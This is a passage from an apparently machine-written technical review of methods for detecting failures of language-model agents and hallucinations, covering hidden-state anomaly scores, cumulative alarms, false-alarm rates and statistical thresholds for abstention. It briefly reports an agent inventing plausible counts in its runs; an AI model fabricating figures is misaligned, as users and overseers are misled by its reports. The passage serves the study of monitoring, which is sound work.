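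Trying more detectors may not help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a case with the density around its neighbours, had a correlation of 0.97. Johnston and colleagues also measured how much each part of the network affected the final answer. Those measurements gave somewhat different results, but simply combining them with the hidden states did not improve detection.

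The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and the detectors flagged those cases too. With Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 0.790 where they differed. Flagging them is useful to someone checking how a model works, but these right answers are false alarms when the goal is to predict failures. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful when little is at stake but probably need to improve before they are relied on when more is at stake.

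### Agent runs as data

A detector can compare the record of an agent's steps with records of earlier runs, but the designer has to decide which earlier runs count as normal. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) used only successful runs. The agent, Llama 3.1 8B, handled simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and the final state of the database determined whether it had succeeded.

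They took the agent's hidden state hₜ just before each action t and measured its distance from the average μ of the successful runs:

zₜ = ‖(hₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √d

where σ holds the standard deviation of each coordinate and d is the number of coordinates. A run's score is its largest zₜ, so one unusual step is enough to raise it. The table compares this with other signals that need no labelled failures. AUROC has failed runs as the positives.

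| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| A language model's judgement of the transcript | 0.433 |
| Distance between text embeddings | 0.551 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.640 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.670 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Distance between hidden states | 0.787 |

Counting steps therefore captured much of the signal. When Naagarajan and Streif removed the effect of transcript length, the AUROC of the hidden-state distance fell to 0.679. On failures in which no tool had returned an error, it was 0.624 (95% interval 0.523 to 0.720).

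The agent failed in 596 of 660 runs, so a detector fitted to all the runs would have learned mostly from failures. Someone therefore has to identify successful runs, but the selection need not be perfect, because the detector was still useful when about 30% of its reference runs were unmarked failures.

### How early a failure shows

An alarm is most useful while there is still time to stop the agent. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a small recurrent network on healthy runs to predict each step from the ones before. Its inputs were the step's text, token probabilities and details of the tools used. The detector adds up its surprise at each step:

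Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + uₜ − κ)

Here uₜ is the standardised prediction error at step t, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose κ is 0.5, the alarm sounds when S exceeds 4, and every step after the agent goes wrong has an error of 1.5. S then rises by 1 per step and triggers the alarm on the fifth step. Adding up errors can reveal a shift too small to notice in one step, but only if the run lasts long enough.

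Many runs end too soon after the agent goes wrong for the detector to catch the failure. On AFTraj-2K, a collection of agent runs from another project, it caught 51% of failures that had at least nine steps left after the agent went wrong, and none that had three or fewer. About 7% of failures had at least nine steps left, while 61% had three or fewer. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the detector caught 4.8% of all failures, even though its AUROC was 0.745.

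Some failures have no moment at which the run goes wrong. When Naagarajan and Streif replayed their 596 failures, they found that a step had put the goal out of reach in only 11% of them. In the rest, the agent stopped while it could still have finished the task. Dubey found that a five-line program caught all seven silent stops in a set of 30 runs, with no false alarms, by checking whether the last step was empty or an unfinished tool call.

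The detection rate also depends on the kind of failure. Across nine sets of runs, the detector caught between 48% and 100% of the loops that Dubey induced, but at most 20% of the cases in which a tool returned the wrong document. Unlike a loop, a wrong document may change only what the agent writes and not what it does.

Other work uses the same vocabulary for different tasks. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) defines anomaly detection as finding failures that raise no error, so "anomaly" there means failure. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor on labelled failures, using more than 60,000 runs, half of them with planted errors. It reached an F1 of 0.82 and correctly located and described the error in 54% of cases. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), by contrast, learns only from successful runs. It models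 how hidden states change from step to step, then looks for steps in a failed run that depart from the pattern.

### Usual failures and unusual successes

When used to predict failure, anomaly detection misses common failures because they look normal, and it wrongly flags successes that are unusual. As with OOD detection, a better detector can't remove either limit.

A failure can look normal, as when an agent invents a plausible number. In Dubey's 30 runs, which had no planted errors, the agent made up a count three times, and the detectors caught one of the three. Over all 11 failures, the detectors' AUROC was between 0.31 and 0.42, so they tended to rate failed runs as more normal than successful ones.

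Direct checks can work better than anomaly detection when the task allows them. Dubey wrote a program that recalculated each run's stated total from its tool results. On another set of runs, such checks caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the anomaly detector caught 54% and raised 11 false alarms. The shop could likewise compare every refund with the price on the receipt.

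Unusual successes are common after a change to the system. When Dubey calibrated a detector on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, it flagged 75% of the healthy runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. Recalibrating it on Llama's own healthy runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. In Naagarajan and Streif's experiments, using a different model to play the simulated customer lowered the AUROC of the text-embedding distance from 0.805 to 0.547 but hardly affected the hidden-state distance.

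Whether a detector should flag an unusual but successful run depends on what the detector is for. Liu and colleagues count a run with needless extra steps as an anomaly even if it completes the task. Flagging such runs would help a team trying to save compute, but not one trying to catch wrong refunds.

### Rare failures and false alarms

Most alerts are false when failures are rare, even if the detector is good. Suppose that 1 action in 1,000 is a failure, and that a detector catches 95% of failures and flags 5% of normal actions. Out of 100,000 actions:

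| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal actions | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| All actions | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts are right, or about 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of actions that fail, r the share of failures caught and f the share of normal actions flagged, then

precision = r · p / (r · p + f · (1 − p))

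This detector would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1% for half of its alerts to be correct. A detector can have this problem even when its AUROC is high.

Naagarajan and Streif report that, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, their detector's precision would be 0.25 if 5% of runs failed and 0.06 if 1% did. Both figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures. If 1 run in 1,000 failed, its precision would be about 0.006.

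Checking every action makes false alarms even more frequent. If a normal run has 20 actions, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 64% of normal runs will have at least one.

The alerts can still save work. In the example, an employee who reviews the 5,090 flagged actions, about 5% of the total, finds 95 of the 100 failures. For this reason, Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their detector to decide which runs people should review first.

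A second automatic check could shorten the queue of alerts. Dubey measured a language-model judge that caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of healthy runs. If a judge with those rates were applied to the 5,090 alerts, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 312 alerts would remain, and 17% of them would be real failures. But it would also discard 43 of the 95 failures that the detector had caught.

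## Choosing a threshold with a bound on errors

A system needs a threshold to act on a score, but a threshold that looked safe on a calibration set may let through more errors in use. Some of the thresholds that Phillips and colleagues chose gave error rates far from their targets. A statistical bound shows how far the true error rate could exceed the observed one, so a team can leave enough margin.

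Geifman and El-Yaniv built such a bound into selective prediction for image classifiers. Their procedure works with any confidence score:

1. Run the model on a calibration set, mark each output right or wrong, and rank the outputs by confidence.
2. For each threshold under consideration, count the outputs above it and the errors among them.
3. From these counts, calculate an upper limit on the true error rate above the threshold.
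4. Among the thresholds whose limit is within the target, choose the one with the highest coverage.

The user sets the target error rate and δ, the accepted chance of exceeding it. The error rate among released outputs then stays within the target with probability at least 1 − δ over the random choice of calibration set. A poor score doesn't break this guarantee, but it lowers coverage because the system has to withhold more outputs.

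### The limit for one threshold

Suppose the shop fixes a threshold in advance, and all n of the calibration replies that pass it are right. If the true error rate were b, the chance of n right replies in a row would be (1 − b)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of b that makes this chance 5%:

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The limit is 4.95% for n = 59 and 1.00% for n = 299, so the shop needs about 300 passing replies with no errors before it can claim an error rate of at most 1%.

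If k of the n replies are wrong, the limit is the value of b that solves

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j replies out of n. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson limit. For a limit of 5%, the shop needs 59 replies if none are wrong, 93 if one is wrong and 124 if two are.

### Why trying many thresholds needs a correction

The calculation assumes that the shop chose its threshold before seeing the results. If it tries many thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes, that threshold is more likely to have passed by luck. If the true error rate were just above the target at each of 20 thresholds and the tests were independent, at least one would pass 64% of the time. Real thresholds are tested on many of the same replies, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

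The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds. Here is an example with 500 calibration replies, a target of 10% and δ = 5%:

| Threshold | Replies released | Wrong | Observed error rate | Limit for one threshold | Limit corrected for four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 | 1.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 18 | 6.0% | 8.8% | 9.8% |
| 0.80 | 350 | 25 | 7.1% | 9.8% | 10.9% |
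| 0.70 | 400 | 32 | 8.0% | 10.6% | 11.6% |

All four observed rates are below 10%, but with the correction only the first two thresholds pass. The shop would choose 0.85 and release 60% of its replies.

Geifman and El-Yaniv kept the correction small with a binary search. It starts in the middle of the ranking, then moves to a looser threshold if the limit is within the target and to a stricter one if it isn't. With 5,000 calibration images, the search tries 13 thresholds, so δ is divided by 13. Their proof treats these thresholds as fixed, although each one after the first depends on the errors found at the previous one. The correction is still sufficient if the true error rate rises steadily as the threshold falls.

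With δ set to 0.1%, their system released predictions for 79% of CIFAR-10 photographs under a 1% error target, and its error rate on new photographs was 0.92%. On ImageNet, where a prediction counted as right if the true label was among the network's top five guesses, the system reached 59% coverage under a 2% target. The error rate on new images was below the calculated limit in every test they reported.

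*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each threshold as a separate hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the error rate above the threshold exceeds the target, and rejecting it certifies the threshold as safe. One of the paper's procedures, fixed-sequence testing, avoids dividing δ among the thresholds. The team decides the order of the thresholds beforehand, usually from strictest to loosest, tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first one that fails. The procedure can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

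In the table, fixed-sequence testing passes 0.95, 0.85 and 0.80, then stops at 0.70. The shop can therefore use 0.80 and release 70% of its replies. The sequence shouldn't begin with a threshold that very few replies pass. Even 20 replies without an error give a limit of 13.9%, so the procedure would stop immediately. In their test of selective classification, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds that fewer than 25 calibration images passed.

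### Conformal prediction and exchangeability

Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, instead of releasing or withholding a single answer. In the most common version, the program scores how badly the correct answer to each calibration question fits the model's output. With 99 calibration questions, it takes the 90th-smallest score as the cut-off. The set for a new question contains every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. The correct answer to the new question is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has a 90% chance of being in the set.

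This argument requires the calibration questions and the new question to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. This holds for random draws from one unchanging source, but it fails if customers ask about different things next month than they did last month. The binomial limit requires the slightly stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws from the same distribution. If 40 of the shop's 59 error-free replies answered the same question, the 59 replies would be much weaker evidence than the limit of 4.95% suggests.

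A guarantee that 90% of sets contain the right answer doesn't limit the error rate of single answers. The shop can't tell a customer that she has "14 or 30 days", so it could reply only when the set has one member. But the guarantee covers all the sets together, not the one-member sets alone. Out of 1,000 sets, about 100 may miss the right answer. If all 100 are among 500 one-member sets, 20% of the replies will be wrong.

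### A confidence-interval rule for abstention

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) bounds the error rate of single answers directly. Its rule, CIC, tests a list of thresholds fixed before anyone sees the calibration results, divides δ by the length of the list and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it finds either no threshold or one whose true error rate is within the target.

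They compare the Clopper–Pearson limit with a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality:

b = k/n + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

The simpler formula gives a much higher limit when errors are rare. For 59 replies without an error, the limit is 15.9% instead of 4.95%, and the shop would need 600 such replies to bring it down to 5%.

The experiments used seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The confidence score was semantic entropy, computed from ten sampled answers. Dong and Shinnou split each dataset in half at random 100 times, using one half for calibration and the other for testing. The table gives average results with the Clopper–Pearson limit on CommonsenseQA (CSQA).

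| Model | Error rate, answering everything | Error rate, 10% target | Coverage, 10% target | Coverage, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 9.2% | 76.6% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 39.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | usually no threshold |

With Vicuna-13B and a 5% target, the rule found a threshold in only 14 of the 100 splits, and the error rate in those 14 averaged 5.5%. This is consistent with the guarantee, under which finding no threshold counts as a success. But when most calibration sets yield no threshold, those that do probably happened to contain few errors. A team that finds no threshold therefore shouldn't keep drawing new calibration sets until one yields a threshold.

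The experiments were also less strict than the theory, because Dong and Shinnou tried every calibration score as a threshold without dividing δ. They justify this by citing fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, but their published algorithm continues after one. They report average error rates rather than how often the error rate exceeded the target, so the results don't test the guarantee directly.

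The limit also depends on how the team marks answers. On TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, so the limit applies to errors by that measure. If a marking program marks wrong answers as right, the true error rate can exceed the target, and the calibration results won't show this.

### When an average hides a bad group

Suppose the shop releases 1,000 replies, 900 about returns and 100 about warranties, and 27 of the returns replies and 40 of the warranty replies are wrong. The overall error rate is 6.7%, within a target of 10%, but 40% of the warranty replies are wrong.

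*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) gives each group of questions its own threshold. The groups form a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject. The system first tries the threshold for the most specific group that a question belongs to. If the answer doesn't pass, or the group has no safe threshold, the system tries the next group up. It abstains if the answer passes none of the thresholds.

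The larger groups therefore receive only the questions that the smaller ones didn't answer, which tend to be harder, so Salem and colleagues calibrate each larger group on those questions. They also divide δ by the number of groups. In the version with the strongest guarantee, each level of the tree has its own calibration data. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error rates at all thresholds should then be within the target simultaneously. But if a small group falls back on a larger group's threshold, the guarantee covers it only as part of the larger group's average.

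The main experiments used a version that calibrates all levels on the same data, which weakens the guarantee slightly. The target error rate was 10% and δ was 5%. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which has no subject labels, so the groups were easy, medium and hard questions, based on the model's confidence. The last two columns show how often the overall error rate on the test half exceeded 10% in 500 random splits.

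| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, hierarchy | Over target, one threshold | Over target, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the target about twice as often as δ allows. A likely reason is that Salem and colleagues tried 100 thresholds but corrected only for the number of groups. They blame the small calibration sets, which is a less likely reason because the Clopper–Pearson limit is valid for any sample size. Chance variation in the test half also adds some apparent violations.

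The hierarchy did better mostly because it answered fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until it had the same coverage, it protected the worst-off group about equally well. With Qwen, that group exceeded the target in 1.0% of splits under either method. The hierarchy can still be useful because it finds a safe level of coverage automatically, whereas the matched threshold's coverage had to be taken from the hierarchy.

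Separate limits also need a lot of marked data. For 20 groups, a 10% target and δ = 5%, the shop would need at least 57 error-free replies in each group, or 1,140 in total.

### Novelty detection as a hypothesis test

Statistical tests can also set the threshold for a novelty detector. The null hypothesis is that a new case comes from the same distribution as the reference cases. The conformal p-value compares the new case's novelty score with the scores of n reference cases:

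p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (1 + n)

If 4 of 99 normal refunds in the reference set score at least as high as a new refund, the new refund's p-value is (4 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.05. Flagging every refund with a p-value of at most 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% on average, provided that new normal refunds are exchangeable with those in the reference set. With n normal refunds in the reference set, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them.

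Li, Magesh and Veeravalli apply this test to hallucinations in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. Their reference cases are prompts that the model answers correctly. For each new prompt, they sample 20 answers and compute four scores:

- semantic entropy;
- a version of semantic entropy that groups answers by a different procedure;
- the overlap in wording between the answers, measured by ROUGE-L;
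- a spectral score, which treats the answers as points in a network linked by their similarity and roughly counts the separate clusters.

Each score gives a p-value. The method sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and flags the prompt if the j-th one is at most

α · j / (K · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K))

for any j, where α is the allowed false-alarm rate. The full formula also includes a small margin for the limited size of the reference set. With four scores and α = 0.10, the cut-offs are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.030, 0.032, 0.035 and 0.200 would flag the prompt because the third is below 0.036, although none of them is below the first cut-off. Several moderately unusual scores can therefore count as much as one extreme score.

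If the reference set is large enough, the false-alarm rate on correctly answered prompts is at most α with high probability. This guarantee doesn't limit how many hallucinations the method misses. Suppose 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong and the method flags 10% of the correct ones. If it also flags 70% of the wrong ones, 12.5% of the unflagged answers are wrong. If it flags only 40% of the wrong ones, 22.2% of the unflagged answers are wrong.

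The table gives the percentage of hallucinations caught at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B: CoQA / TriviaQA | Mistral 7B: CoQA / TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 50.5 / 80.8 | 51.5 / 75.9 |
| Semantic entropy, other grouping | 65.8 / 86.6 | 56.3 / 77.8 |
| Overlap in wording | 68.3 / 57.3 | 40.0 / 45.0 |
| Spectral score | 63.1 / 85.9 | 61.1 / 84.8 |
| All four combined | 65.1 / 88.0 | 57.2 / 81.7 |

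Across four models and these two datasets, the combination was best in three of the eight tests and never worst. It mainly protects against a bad choice of score. On school mathematics problems, overlap in wording detected no hallucinations, while the combination detected 86% to 93% and the spectral score alone detected 92% to 97%.

These experiments don't test the guarantee, because the researchers adjusted the cut-offs to produce the 10% false-alarm rate. The labels may also favour the four scores, which all measure how mixed a prompt's answers are. A prompt counted as correctly answered only if at least 18 of its 20 sampled answers were right, so any prompt with very mixed answers counted as a hallucination. Someone has to mark answers to build the reference set, and this also identifies failures. A team could use the reference set and the failures together to bound the error rate of its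 released answers directly.

### How a change in the questions breaks the limit

Suppose the shop's assistant gets 4% of its released replies about returns wrong and 20% of those about warranties. During calibration, 80% of the released replies are about returns and the rest are about warranties, so the overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. Then the shop starts selling a product that often breaks, and warranties come to account for half of the released replies. The error rate rises to 12%, above the 10% target, although the model and threshold haven't changed. A larger calibration set from the earlier period wouldn't have prevented this.

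Salem and colleagues produced a similar change by calibrating on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raising the share of hard ones to half. With a single threshold, Qwen's error rate exceeded the 10% target in 47% of splits and Llama's in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the target in any split. If the error rate in every group is below 10%, it is below 10% for any mix of the groups. This protection fails if the questions within a group become harder.

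Changing the prompt can also raise the error rate at a fixed threshold. When Salem and colleagues changed Qwen's prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning, the error rate at the old threshold rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. A prompt in formal academic language raised it only to 7.8%.

### Reweighting, recalibration and warnings

Reweighting makes the old calibration set resemble the new questions. Each calibration case gets the weight

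w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

In the shop's example, warranty replies get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and return replies get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted error rate is 12%, which correctly shows that the threshold is no longer safe. But uneven weights make the estimate less precise. With these weights, 300 calibration replies give only about as much precision as 192 equally weighted ones, and the ordinary binomial limit no longer applies.

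Reweighting also assumes that the error rate for each kind of question hasn't changed. If the shop rewrites its warranty terms and the assistant now gets 40% of its warranty replies wrong, the true error rate is 22%, but the weighted estimate is still 12%. Reweighting also can't account for questions in Catalan if the calibration set had none. Salem and colleagues tried reweighting when they moved a threshold for Llama from MMLU-Pro, a set of harder exam questions, to ARC-Challenge. Coverage rose from 29% to 38%, but they don't report the error rates, so it isn't clear whether the system stayed within its target.

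Recalibration on newly marked answers is more reliable because it doesn't require anyone to know what has changed. In the same test, 25 marked ARC questions were too few to certify any threshold. Coverage was 28% with 50 questions, 56% with 100 and 70% with 500. Adding the old MMLU-Pro questions to the 500 new ones lowered coverage to 42%. For the step-by-step prompt, recalibration reduced the error rate from 20.3% to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%.

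Marking takes time, so errors can get through before the new threshold is ready. Each recalibration also brings another risk of choosing a bad threshold. If the shop recalibrates every month with δ = 5% and the results are independent, the chance that at least one threshold in a year lets the error rate exceed the target can be as high as 46%. Setting δ to 0.4% each month would keep that chance below 5%.

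While the shop waits for marked answers, it can use an OOD detector to hold back unfamiliar questions. Angelopoulos and colleagues combined one such detector, ODIN, with conformal prediction on CIFAR-10. They chose both cut-offs so that the system would reject at most 5% of familiar images and its prediction sets would contain the right class for at least 99% of the rest. The system also rejected more than 99% of a sample of ImageNet images. The guarantee covers only the two figures for familiar images, so the system might still accept a different kind of unfamiliar image.

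The shop could also use the detector to decide when to recalibrate. If it flags 5% of calibration questions, it should flag about 20 of the 400 questions in an ordinary week. If it flags 48, the mix of questions has almost certainly changed. But the detector might miss the rise in warranty questions, since the calibration set already contained many of them, so the shop should also count questions by subject. A detector that reads only the customer's question would also miss a change to the assistant's prompt. In Salem and colleagues' test, coverage at the old threshold fell from 87% to 67% when the prompt changed. A team could have noticed that drop before marking any answers.
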